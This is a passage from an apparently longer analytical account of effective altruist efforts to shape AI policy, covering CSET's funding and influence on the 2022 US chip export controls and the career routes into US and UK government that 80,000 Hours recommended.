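Only Toner among these seven had come from an organisation closely tied to effective altruism, which made CSET unlike most of the places 80,000 Hours had been sending people. An effective altruist who joined as a research fellow could learn from former officials how an agency makes decisions, which few people at GovAI could have taught them.

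### What Washington offered

Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* quotes Matheny as saying that demand for policy analysis on AI had "grown much faster than the supply". Toner said that officials deal with so many subjects that they struggle to tell good analysis from clichés on technical ones. Georgetown was a good place to help them because it had a strong reputation in security studies and many connections to people in power.

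CSET's researchers typically spent several months on a question, then published a long report and a shorter piece, such as a newspaper article. Toner said that a new publication also gives researchers an excuse to contact officials, and officials an excuse to invite them in. CSET also answered specific questions from government offices at short notice.

CSET's early work on immigration shows how it was meant to help officials. Many people in Washington wanted to know whether the United States had enough AI experts. CSET gathered statistics on where students and researchers were and how they moved between countries, while one of its fellows looked for specific changes to make to the rules for work visas and green cards. Toner thought officials badly needed someone with the time to turn a general aim into three things they could do. She didn't expect most of CSET's value to come from brilliant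 new ideas.

CSET also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology create a national facility for testing AI products and try to develop technical standards for safety and reliability. Within about six months, it had more to propose than Flynn had thought possible in 2017, because it worked on AI that already existed. Proposing a visa reform didn't require knowing how advanced AI would arrive, but it was hard to say how much such a reform would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

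Toner said GovAI looked at somewhat bigger questions than CSET and took a more global view. CSET had invested heavily in data scientists, who collected research papers, investment records, job adverts and CVs. CSET was betting that intelligence agencies had overlooked some of this material because it was public.

CSET's other main goal was to train people for government. It wanted research fellows with a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience, and hoped that some would later take government jobs. Toner had noticed a difference between colleagues who had worked in an agency and those who hadn't, so people who went into government and came back would also improve CSET's research. A British university could teach an American about AI policy, but it would have been harder for it to introduce them to future employers in government.

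By the time CSET announced its 2021 funding, former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress, and some current staff were on fellowships in government. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that more than 70 students had worked as research assistants on CSET's reports.

### More than $100 million

Open Philanthropy gave CSET two more large grants before the first had run out. The Hewlett Foundation, which had no particular connection to effective altruism, paid for a separate project on AI and cybersecurity.

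| Date | Funder | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Five years |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million | Two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | Not stated |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million | Three years |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3 million | Three years |

Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists the August 2021 grant as $38.92 million. CSET put the increase in its funding at $42 million and said that this raised the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy's three grants add up to $101.92 million with the first figure and $105 million with the second, so CSET's total is consistent with either.

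Either way, Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the money in the table. By July 2022, it had given CSET about 34 times as much as it had given GovAI directly. This spending suggests that Open Philanthropy put much more weight on advising Washington than on the research agenda in Oxford, though a think tank with more than 50 full-time staff also costs more to run.

Murdick, by then the director, told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was a validation. The new grant showed that Open Philanthropy was happy, but the funder was judging its own earlier decision. CSET's output is better evidence. It had published more than 120 reports, and its work had been cited by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on AI, although Matheny was one of the commission's members.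 A citation shows that somebody in government found a report useful, but not that the report changed a decision or that the decision was a good one.

Relying on one donor also exposed CSET to criticism. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described it as "funded almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that this kind of influence was "all kind of hidden". He and other critics feared that Open Philanthropy's grantees would draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from problems such as bias and misinformation.

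CSET replied that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms that AI was already causing. Its work on immigration rules and testing standards supports the second point, since both are current concerns rather than speculative ones. The first is harder to check. As Murdick pointed out, grants for general support leave researchers freer than payments for particular reports would. But when one funder supplies nearly all of an organisation's money, staff may wonder what the funder would like even if it gives no instructions.

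### The risks Open Philanthropy saw

Open Philanthropy published its doubts when it made the first grant. One was that CSET depended heavily on Matheny, and that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*, which describes the January 2021 grant, names him as CSET's leader. The August grant was nearly five times as large, and its description names no leader.

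CSET coped with Matheny's departure because other founders could take over. Murdick succeeded him, and by 2025 Toner was interim executive director. Open Philanthropy also remained confident in Matheny. According to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, it gave $10.5 million in October 2023 to RAND, the think tank he led by then, to spend at his discretion.

Another doubt was that it might be too early to give useful advice, because the risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood. This remained largely true for the next few years. At the end of 2020, Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, was still unsure whether tighter regulation would help. In the meantime, CSET could advise officials on students, standards and computer chips, and it built a reputation that might matter later. Dafoe similarly argued that most of the value of early research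 lies in the experts it produces.

The third doubt was that CSET might draw officials' attention to AI and so prompt heavy regulation too soon. That didn't happen in the way Open Philanthropy seems to have imagined. The United States had no general law on advanced AI by the end of 2022, and the reporting rule in Biden's executive order was still a year away. But in October 2022 the government took a major step on AI aimed at China.

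### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the Department of Commerce restricted China's ability to obtain or make advanced chips and to build and maintain supercomputers. *A Seismic Shift*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, called these restrictions the most expansive use of export controls in decades.

CSET had studied the subject for years. One of its researchers, Saif Khan, had analysed the semiconductor supply chain. Muehlhauser listed this analysis among the work he suspected had slightly improved the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, a much more critical piece by jacobkdavis, called Khan the leading spokesman for the "semiconductor embargo".

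Critics on the left saw the controls as proof that effective altruists were making the world more dangerous. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists had played a key role in the decision because they feared what an authoritarian government might do with advanced AI. A second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), accused the movement's think tanks of presenting AI as a new arms race. Brundage had warned newcomers about this danger in 2017.

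Some evidence suggests that CSET's people mattered. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny and Buchanan. Transformer is critical of the race story even though its main funder, as it discloses, is Open Philanthropy.

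The same article gives reasons to doubt that CSET was the main cause. American fears of losing to China in AI took off in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world by 2030, and CSET didn't exist until 2019. Technology and defence companies used those fears to argue for lighter regulation and bigger military contracts. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. CSET probably did more to show officials how they could restrict China's chips than to make them want to.

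### Could CSET avoid the race?

In 2019, Toner tried to calm people down when she testified to a commission that Congress had set up to look for risks in America's dealings with China. She told its members not to think of AI as a widget they could lock inside the country. Researchers share most of their results freely online, and the same methods are useful in hospitals and schools. She also suggested testing claims about AI by replacing the term with "advanced statistics" to see if they still made sense.

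She told Wiblin that controls on AI research could backfire. Under American rules, letting a foreigner work on a controlled technology in an American laboratory counts as an export, because it transfers knowledge to a foreigner. If the government applied this rule to machine learning, many of the best researchers would probably leave, and the United States would fall behind. She also thought talk of an AI arms race was premature, because machine learning was then too brittle for the battlefield and the Chinese government's public statements were mostly about economic growth.

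This conflicts less directly with the case for chip controls than it might seem to. A chip resembles a widget much more than an algorithm does, because it has to be made in a factory and shipped, and the United States dominated important steps in its production. A ban on selling chips also doesn't stop an American laboratory from hiring a Chinese researcher or publishing a paper.

Some of what Toner said is harder to reconcile with the controls. She worried that Washington spent too much time on how to stop China's rise and too little on whether it could. She said the United States had been the only superpower for only about 30 years and might do better to think about "US interests as opposed to US supremacy". Three years later, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Open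 Philanthropy had created CSET partly to make officials less preoccupied with such a lead.

A supporter of the controls could answer that a lead helps safety by giving American companies time to test a dangerous system before a rival catches up. But the extra time helps only if companies use it for safety work, and it may be short. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes smuggling and a huge Chinese effort to do without Western chip technology. If that effort succeeds, the United States will have less to offer or withhold in any later negotiation over AI.

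CSET's way of choosing topics made the problem hard to escape. Toner said that many of its subjects came from conversations with officials, and in 2019 the officials mostly wanted to know about competition with China. CSET earned their trust by answering their questions. But a think tank that publishes report after report comparing the United States with China may strengthen the belief that this comparison is the one that matters, even if each report is careful and some say the danger is exaggerated.

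CSET also studied cooperation. Muehlhauser's list of helpful research includes a 2019 paper by CSET researchers Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on ways for rival powers to work together on AI safety. Officials could use the research on chips and ignore that paper, and CSET could not prevent this.

The controls proved less secure than the idea of a race. Transformer reports that officials under President Trump still said the United States had to beat China, but some now argued for doing so by having Chinese AI run on American chips.

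## Which routes into the US government were recommended?

CSET could employ only a fraction of the hundreds of people 80,000 Hours wanted in American AI policy. When 80,000 Hours revised Bowerman's article in July 2023, it ranked seven routes for the rest. It put a job at a leading AI company first, then fellowships that include a government post, a graduate course in AI policy, think tanks, Congress, a prestigious degree followed by an agency job, and contract work for a military or intelligence research agency. 80,000 Hours called the order highly uncertain. At least one of the fellowships it named didn't exist when the article first appeared in 2019.

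### Where the routes led

In the executive branch, people aimed for one of about 4,000 political appointments or about 7,000 posts in the Senior Executive Service. In Congress, they usually aimed for a job with a committee, often after a few years working for an individual lawmaker.

| Job | Usual way in | Main influence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Selection by the president, vice president or an agency head | Setting an agency's direction | Until the administration ends, at most |
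| Senior Executive Service | Promotion within the civil service | Putting appointees' decisions into practice | Continues under the next president |
| Committee staff | Experience with an individual lawmaker | Drafting and changing bills | Depends on elections |
| A lawmaker's personal staff | An internship or junior job | Advising one lawmaker on many subjects | Depends on that lawmaker's career |

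80,000 Hours expected political appointees to have the most influence over AI, but their jobs are less secure than civil servants'. If each party holds the White House half the time, and an important decision about AI is equally likely to come in any year, someone who can serve only as a Democratic appointee has a 50% chance of being out of government when it comes. To achieve as much on average as a senior civil servant, they would need twice as much influence while in office.

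Many appointees come from companies, universities, think tanks or the armed forces rather than rising through the civil service. But few people begin at the White House, whose offices have only about 2,000 staff. Most arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank.

In its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours wrote that congressional jobs usually carry more influence in the Senate than in the House, on a committee than in a single lawmaker's office, and with the majority party than with the minority. A single senator can stall a bill, which a House member usually can't. Committees decide whether bills move forward, and the majority decides which ones come to a vote.

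### A law or policy degree

80,000 Hours advised against joining an agency in an entry-level job, because it is hard to rise from the bottom. It recommended getting a degree first and starting higher up. Its preferred options included a law degree from Yale or Harvard, or possibly another of the top six law schools, and a degree in security studies, public policy or international relations from one of the top six policy schools. An American law degree takes three years, and a policy master's usually takes two.

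Credentials matter partly because Washington is so large that officials often have to make quick judgements about people they have never met. A degree from a well-known university helps, though how much seems to depend on who is president. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term, so most staff had no such degree under either president. The figures don't show that the degrees got people hired, since students at those universities may already be unusually ambitious or well connected.

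The drawbacks are cost and delay. Someone who borrows heavily for law school may find it hard to live on a government salary. A degree also helps less in Congress, where most jobs require few formal credentials.

### Starting in Congress

80,000 Hours particularly recommended interning in Congress during or after a master's degree, or straight after college for people with a reason not to do a master's. An intern won't specialise in AI and will probably spend much of their time answering phones. But a strong performer may reach an influential policy job within two or three years, which would be very fast at an agency.

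This was one reason to prefer Congress to a graduate-entry agency job. 80,000 Hours also thought people would learn more and make better contacts in Congress. In its 2025 guide, it wrote that three years as a congressional staffer often suggest more practical knowledge of policy and politics than three years at a think tank.

Entry-level pay is low, though, and people often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. Staff also have to cover many subjects. 80,000 Hours heard of people with science backgrounds who became responsible for important issues outside their expertise because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical.

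Congressional staff almost always have to pick a party, and few switch later. In its newer review of the path, 80,000 Hours warned that for many jobs, even a past donation can effectively tie someone to one party.

Officials also recommended a tactic for getting ahead anywhere in government: find someone who is rising quickly, win their trust and become indispensable to them. They thought this could lead to influence faster than almost any other route. But it depends heavily on choosing the right person, and the officials who recommended it may have been the ones who chose well. If that person loses an election or falls out with the president, their assistant may have to start again.

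### Think tanks

Think tanks let people try policy work, publish and meet officials without joining the government. 80,000 Hours suggested CSET, the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center, but warned that their jobs were usually very competitive. CSET wanted its fellows to have research experience, so a recent graduate without it was more likely to start as an assistant, and might spend six months to two years helping with research and organising events.

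A new administration often recruits from think tanks that share its politics. A junior researcher can sometimes follow a senior colleague into government and skip several years of promotions. Many think tanks also hire non-US citizens, who can't hold most federal jobs.

The main drawback of working at a think tank is distance from the people who make decisions. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, said that most think tanks would probably fail most of the time if judged by whether their policies got implemented. A junior researcher is therefore more likely to gain career capital than to change a policy.

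### Agency jobs and the Presidential Management Fellowship

Applying directly to an agency can be slow and confusing. Agencies have strict rules about how to format an application, and applicants may wait months for a reply. Fellowships let people avoid many of these obstacles.

The best-known option for someone finishing a graduate degree was the Presidential Management Fellowship, which began in 1978 and offered a two-year, full-time, paid post in an agency. The Presidential Management Fellows Program's *Class of 2019 Finalist Informational Webinar* (2018) explained that finalists had a year to find an agency that would appoint them, so becoming a finalist didn't guarantee a job.

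The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran the fellowship, chose 351 finalists from 4,045 applicants for the class of 2019 (OPM, 2019) and 551 from more than 6,800, or about 8%, for the class of 2021 (OPM, 2020). The fellowship covered every area of government, so most finalists had nothing to do with AI. Someone who got in still had to find an office that worked on AI, or use the two years to learn how an agency operates.

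### A technical PhD, then a fellowship

Scientists and engineers had other programmes, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fellowship, which places people with science doctorates or engineering master's degrees in government for a year or more. The 2025–26 class has 148 fellows, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Men who had not registered at 18 with the Selective Service System, the register for a possible military draft, could be ineligible for both this fellowship and the Presidential Management Fellowship.

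TechCongress places people with technology experience in congressional offices. 80,000 Hours recommended it to mid-career technology professionals, but the programme interpreted that description broadly. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Geoffrey Cain, a journalist who had written a book about Samsung.

Technical expertise was rare in government, and a fellowship let an office try someone out without paying for them. But an American PhD can take six years or more, so someone who started one at 22 and then did a one-year fellowship would be about 29 before they could look for a permanent policy job. This route made most sense for people who already had a PhD, like the machine learning PhD Brundage described in 2017.

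Remco Zwetsloot, who helped CSET recruit in 2019, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that people who knew the technology but had no policy experience were risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical candidates to training programmes, but there were very few.

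### From Open Philanthropy's fellowship to Horizon

In 2021, Open Philanthropy launched a Technology Policy Fellowship, which Zwetsloot ran. It was open to a wider range of people than the older programmes. Recent graduates could work at think tanks for six months, and people with several years' experience could spend a year at an agency, congressional office or think tank. Both groups could apply to stay for a second term. Applicants didn't need policy experience, because Open Philanthropy thought it was easier to teach people how Congress works than to change their personality or how they communicated.

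The technical requirement was also fairly loose. Open Philanthropy told applicants that the standard for "technology expertise" was lower in Washington than in San Francisco, and that experience in health technology could count as relevant to AI. But it looked for people who shared its longtermist priorities, and said this distinguished it from TechCongress and AAAS.

Open Philanthropy supported 15 people in the first class, which started work in the summer of 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to agencies and two to congressional offices. Max Katz, one of the two in Congress, had a physics doctorate and had helped the Department of Energy use supercomputers while working for the chipmaker Nvidia. He joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and supported the Senate's AI caucus.

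The class cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy, or about $191,000 per fellow. That covered running the programme and grants to the fellows and some of the host organisations. At that rate, supporting 200 people for one term each would have cost about $38 million, less than Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET.

Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 to run the fellowship independently. Fellows received about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, and then talked to possible hosts until both sides agreed on a match. In 2023 most earned $105,000 a year, while junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot didn't want to pay so much that the programme attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

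Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice from 2025 mentions more than 85 current and former fellows. If that total includes the 15 fellows from 2022 and there was one class a year, the next three classes averaged more than 20 people.

### Why national security was attractive before 2022

In 2017, Brundage was noncommittal about military and intelligence jobs but named DARPA and IARPA among the places in government that had already funded or done relevant work. Over the next few years, national security became one of the most promising parts of the government for someone worried about advanced AI. Security agencies had more money for AI than most others and took an early interest in it.

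The Department of Defense has a budget of more than $800 billion a year and employs almost three million people. In 2024, federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military systems and $69 million on national AI research institutes. These figures exaggerate the difference in research spending, because the military total includes the high cost of buying drones, but they suggest that more of the jobs were in defense.

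The Pentagon was also setting up an AI centre, and in 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which needed staff and outside advice. There was no similar rush to write general rules for AI companies, so someone who wanted to work on AI in government immediately had a better chance in defence.

For people with technical skills, 80,000 Hours suggested contract work as a technical adviser at DARPA or IARPA. This was a common step towards becoming a programme manager, who might oversee more than $10 million of research a year. 80,000 Hours advised against joining the armed forces for the sake of an AI career, because a recruit would spend years working up through the ranks, at first doing only unrelated work. It was more positive about people who already had military experience, especially graduates of elite academies such as West Point.

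Most national security jobs required US citizenship, and 80,000 Hours told foreign readers in 2019 that some of the best long-term positions in the United States wouldn't be open to them. Many national security jobs also required a security clearance, which can take more than a year. Recent drug use, dual citizenship or a large number of close foreign friends can make a clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours told applicants to keep ten years of records of their addresses and foreign travel.

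This conflicted with some of the movement's other advice. An American who spent a year at GovAI in Oxford would probably make foreign friends. One who followed 80,000 Hours' advice to specialise in China might make friends there, which could count against them more. A person with both options had to consider security clearances before deciding where to study.

Career civil servants in defence can work for presidents of either party, but the top jobs are political appointments. Ties to effective altruism could also become a political label, as in the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

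The government also ended up making some of its most important AI rules outside the Pentagon. The Department of Commerce wrote the 2022 chip controls, although they had a military purpose, and received the reports that Biden's 2023 executive order required from companies. Someone who had specialised in defence could have helped with the chip controls, but might not have been working at Commerce.

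### One graduate, two routes

A 22-year-old US citizen who finished a politics degree in 2019 and wanted to work on AI could have gone straight to work in Congress, or started a master's in security studies that autumn and then joined an agency. The table shows how each route would have looked if it went well.

| Year | Age | Congress | Master's and agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 | Intern in a Senate office | Starts a two-year master's |
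| 2020 | 23 | Junior job in the same office | Becomes a finalist for the Presidential Management Fellowship |
| 2021 | 24 | Starts to cover some policy issues | Graduates and begins a two-year post at Commerce |
| 2022 | 25 | Advises the senator on technology | Second year of the fellowship |
| 2023 | 26 | Moves to the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee | Becomes a permanent policy analyst |

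Both people could plausibly have mid-level jobs by the end of 2023, when governments were paying much more attention to AI. The congressional staffer would have worked for four years and advised a senator on technology. The analyst would have two years' experience and a degree that may help with later promotions, but probably less influence so far.

Only about 8% of applicants to this form of the agency route became finalists that year. Someone who missed out could still apply to agencies directly, but might have started later and in a lower post. 80,000 Hours gave no comparable figure for how many interns reach a committee, so it's hard to say which route was more likely to work.

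The staffer's position also depended on party. A Democratic staffer in the Senate would have been in the majority from January 2021 to January 2025, while one in the House would have lost the majority in January 2023, just as ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI. The analyst at Commerce could have stayed through both changes.

Congress was the better choice for someone who expected the big decisions about AI soon. The master's made more sense for someone who was preparing for the 2030s or didn't want to join a political party. Neither person would have been senior in 2023, but both could have helped draft or check a policy.

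### Changes to the advice by 2026

The largest of these fellowships, the Presidential Management Fellowship, no longer exists. President Trump ordered an end to it on 19 February 2025, and the Presidential Management Fellows Program's *Termination of the PMF Program* (2025) cancelled that year's applications. Fields and Fernando (2025) reported in *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* that the government had also dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave. Fellows were on probation for two years, and the administration had ordered agencies to lay off nearly all probationary employees.

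The analyst in the example would have finished probation in 2023. If they had worked for two years before starting the master's, they would have begun the fellowship in 2023 and still been on probation when the layoffs came. Recent hires lacked the job security that had made the civil service look safer than political jobs.

The other programmes were still running in 2026.

| Programme | Main applicants | Recent size | Status in 2026 |
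|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Management Fellowship | People with graduate degrees | 825 finalists for 2024 | Ended in 2025 |
| AAAS fellowship | Scientists and engineers | 148 in 2025–26 | Running |
| TechCongress | People with technology experience | 15 in 2026 | Running |
| Horizon Fellowship | Experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies | More than 100 current and former fellows | Recruiting for 2027 |
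| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Technologists joining agencies for a year | 17 in 2026 | Running |

If Horizon takes about 20 people a year, the four surviving programmes have roughly 200 places between them, about a quarter of the number of finalists for the Presidential Management Fellowship in 2024. Those finalists worked on every kind of policy, so the loss to AI policy was smaller than this comparison suggests. 80,000 Hours' newer review still recommends the cancelled fellowship. The 2024 figure comes from OPM (2024), and the number of innovation fellows comes from Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes its 2026 group as its 16th, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) gives the total for Horizon.

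Some programmes have added AI work. Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) describes a new AAAS group for AI in Congress and placements at think tanks and companies. Horizon also has a part-time programme for people who can't take a full-time fellowship. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) says the programme can support mid-career professionals who need money for a 3-to-12-month transition. The programme offers some of the help that the reader with a mortgage found missing in 2017.

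80,000 Hours has become less enthusiastic about doctorates. In its November 2025 guide, it said they generally weren't worth the time for people who wanted policy careers, unless they had already started one or were aiming for certain agency or research jobs. It still advised people early in their careers not to insist on working on AI if another job would give them better contacts and experience. A good internship might be worth more than a junior AI job with little chance of promotion.

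The guide also recommends working in state government, especially in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. States often act faster than Congress, their jobs are less competitive, and their small staffs can give one capable person a lot of influence. Brundage had seen most of these jobs mainly as a way to get experience. However, Congress could override state AI laws and make some of that work irrelevant.

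80,000 Hours' advice on defence is less settled. In November 2025 it listed the Department of Defense among promising federal departments, but in its newer review it warned of "significant potential for harm" there and said it hadn't recommended many of the department's jobs.

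## What was the advice for people in the United Kingdom?

Most federal jobs in the United States require US citizenship, so few British readers of 80,000 Hours could follow its advice on working in Congress and federal agencies. In 2019, replying for 80,000 Hours to a question about careers in Europe, Bowerman wrote that UK citizens might do better to focus on British AI policy.

Britain was a sensible place to work on AI policy because it had GovAI in Oxford, two research centres in Cambridge, and DeepMind in London. Brundage thought DeepMind was probably the largest group in the Western world trying to build general machine intelligence. His brief advice on getting into British government was to work for a member of parliament, join the business department, or apply to the Civil Service Fast Stream, a graduate scheme that prepares people for senior posts.

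### Joining the civil service

80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, a career review from October 2017, gave much more detail, based on interviews with eight civil servants and a few other people who knew the system. Graduates could apply to the Fast Stream, to a scheme run by a single department such as the Treasury, or directly for a particular job. 80,000 Hours usually recommended a graduate scheme for people with less than four years' work experience. Anyone with more could apply directly for a higher grade.

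British civil servants are politically neutral and keep their jobs when the government changes, so entrants didn't have to tie their careers to a party. Many posts were also open to citizens of Commonwealth and European countries. The drawbacks were slow promotion and a culture that several interviewees called conformist or bureaucratic.

| Level | Median pay in the review | Time to reach it | Year reached |
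|---|---|---|---|
| Higher and senior executive officer | £33,810 | On entry | 2018 |
| Grades 6 and 7 | £54,460 | About 4 years for grade 7 | 2022 |
| Senior civil service | £81,500 | About 15 years | 2033 |

This person would have been in a mid-level job when ChatGPT came out, and more than ten years from a senior one. Someone in a mid-level job could still have influence. One Treasury official told 80,000 Hours that she had determined how £250 million was spent, by persuading senior colleagues while ministers looked only at larger sums.

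80,000 Hours suggested four parts of government to people worried about AI: the Government Office for Science, which had about 80 staff; the National Security Secretariat; the Ministry of Defence's internal think tank; and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. One interviewee expected the last of these to do a lot of AI policy work in future, and its secretary of state published the national AI strategy four years later.

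### Generalists and specialists

The Fast Stream moves people between departments, which gives them contacts across government and a chance to try different kinds of work. It can lead to work on AI. In *Ideological tensions between effective altruism and the UK*, a civil servant describes doing five postings, one at a research centre, before becoming a technical lead on law and AI. But 80,000 Hours heard from people who had learned little in several of their postings, and entrants couldn't count on a posting that involved AI.

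The same civil servant wrote that the service prides itself on generalism and values policymaking skill above subject knowledge. This helps people without a technical degree, who can join an AI team after working on, say, transport. It also means that officials may know little about their subject. The policy leads on the civil servant's team typically had a year or two of experience in the field, while most of the academics they consulted had more than twenty years.

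80,000 Hours advised most people against the analytical schemes, such as statistics, because generalists often decided the main parts of a policy and asked specialists for particular calculations, so specialists could have less influence than they expected. It made an exception for the science and engineering scheme, which it recommended to people with a relevant master's or PhD. It admitted that this might be a mistake if generalists also made the important decisions about science.

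*FAQ UK civil service job applications* suggests starting outside one's preferred area and moving after a few years, when it may be easier to get into a competitive field. This is reasonable advice for someone who expects the big decisions about AI to come late, but someone who already knows the technology and expects those decisions soon has more reason to apply directly for an AI job.

The Fast Stream's purpose has been unclear. In a survey for the Institute for Government's *Tackling the challenges faced by the fast stream*, one member asked whether the scheme was meant for future senior civil servants or for people who were really good at their specialism. The scheme was also less dependable than it looked. Boris Johnson's government decided to pause recruitment for 2023, though the decision didn't last, according to the Institute's *How to reform the civil service fast stream*.

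### Working for an MP

Each MP can employ about three to six people. Their assistants at Westminster write speeches and briefings, follow bills, meet lobbyists and help to run groups of MPs interested in a subject. *Working in Parliament*, written by a former assistant, recommends the job for people early in their careers. In two and a half years, the former assistant had advised on at least two votes they considered very high impact.

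The typical salary was about £25,000, and around 200 people applied for each job. The author thought someone with the right skills and experience might be in the top 15% of applicants, which would still leave 30 strong candidates for each job. Competition was generally weaker for jobs with Conservative and Scottish National Party MPs, because fewer young, qualified people applied for them.

An assistant's influence depends a lot on the MP. The author had assumed it would grow if the MP became a minister, but a commenter had found the opposite. The commenter's MP unexpectedly became a minister at the end of their first week. The MP could then rely on civil servants and a special adviser, a political appointee with expertise in the subject, and the commenter did very little for the rest of the year. An ambitious backbencher interested in AI might have been a better employer.

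The author knew of only a handful of effective altruists who had worked for MPs. The route was therefore neglected, and few people could say how well it worked.

### Think tanks and new organisations

80,000 Hours suggested think tanks and universities to people who wanted to spend most of their time on research. The civil servant who worked on law and AI was less keen on them. Ministers make the decisions and officials recommend and implement them, while outside advisers, in the civil servant's view, have the least influence of the three and need many years to become worth listening to. Outsiders' one advantage is that they can criticise a policy in public, whereas a civil servant has to carry it out.

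Effective altruists also started or joined organisations that brought some of these people together. In 2017, a group of civil servants formed the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), an informal network for colleagues who wanted to do more good in their jobs. It later became Impactful Government Careers, which helps people judge whether a vacancy is likely to matter and coaches them through the application. For 18 months it had one full-time director and some volunteers, until it got funding for about two staff.

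Impactful Government Careers emphasises that it must be impartial and doesn't promote any political view. This is difficult, because deciding which government jobs do the most good requires an opinion about which problems matter most. But ministers still make the decisions, and giving them better evidence is part of a civil servant's job.

Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017 with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. All-party groups bring together MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest, and have no formal powers or public funding. Volunteers ran this one until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over with about £30,000. Hilton was a former civil servant who had founded Effective Altruism London, and Baylon had worked on defence and at think tanks.

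In the 13 months to June 2021, the group cost £63,500 and had the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, credited it with two significant changes: the UK government had promised to review how it assessed risks, and the Scottish government planned to appoint a Future Generations Commissioner. They estimated that the group achieved one important policy change for about every £35,000 spent.

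This would be remarkably cheap if the changes had lasted and the group had caused them. In December 2025, Sam Hilton's *APPG for Future Generations past impact review* found that the UK had made incremental improvements to how it managed extreme risks, and that Scotland was somewhat unlikely to get its commissioner. Hilton was proud of the work but thought more specific proposals might have achieved more. AI was only a small part of the group's work, as it spent much of its time on disaster planning and a bill to protect future generations.

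The group was small and fragile. Hilton cut his hours when money ran short in early 2021. By June 2022 the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. When Baylon, by then the only employee, had a family emergency in 2024, nobody could take over and the group lost its registration. It began holding events again in November 2025.

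### *Future Proof*

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank that introduces officials to academics who study extreme risks. One founder, Sophie Dannreuther, had worked in seven government departments and co-founded HIPE. The other, Angus Mercer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development.

In June 2021, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) recommended what the government should do over the next 12 months about AI, biosecurity and other extreme risks. It argued that the government could make a great deal of progress by spending tens of millions of pounds, when COVID-19 had cost the country more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. One of the lead authors, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, had advised the prime minister's office. The other authors included Sam Hilton, as well as Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung,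 all three of whom later worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

The timing was good, and looked much like one of Kingdon's policy windows. The pandemic had made politicians more interested in disasters they had neglected, and the government was already writing several relevant strategies, including a promised AI strategy. In a launch statement from the Future of Humanity Institute, Mercer said that the AI strategy must have resilience to extreme risks at its "very heart".

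### The 2021 AI strategy

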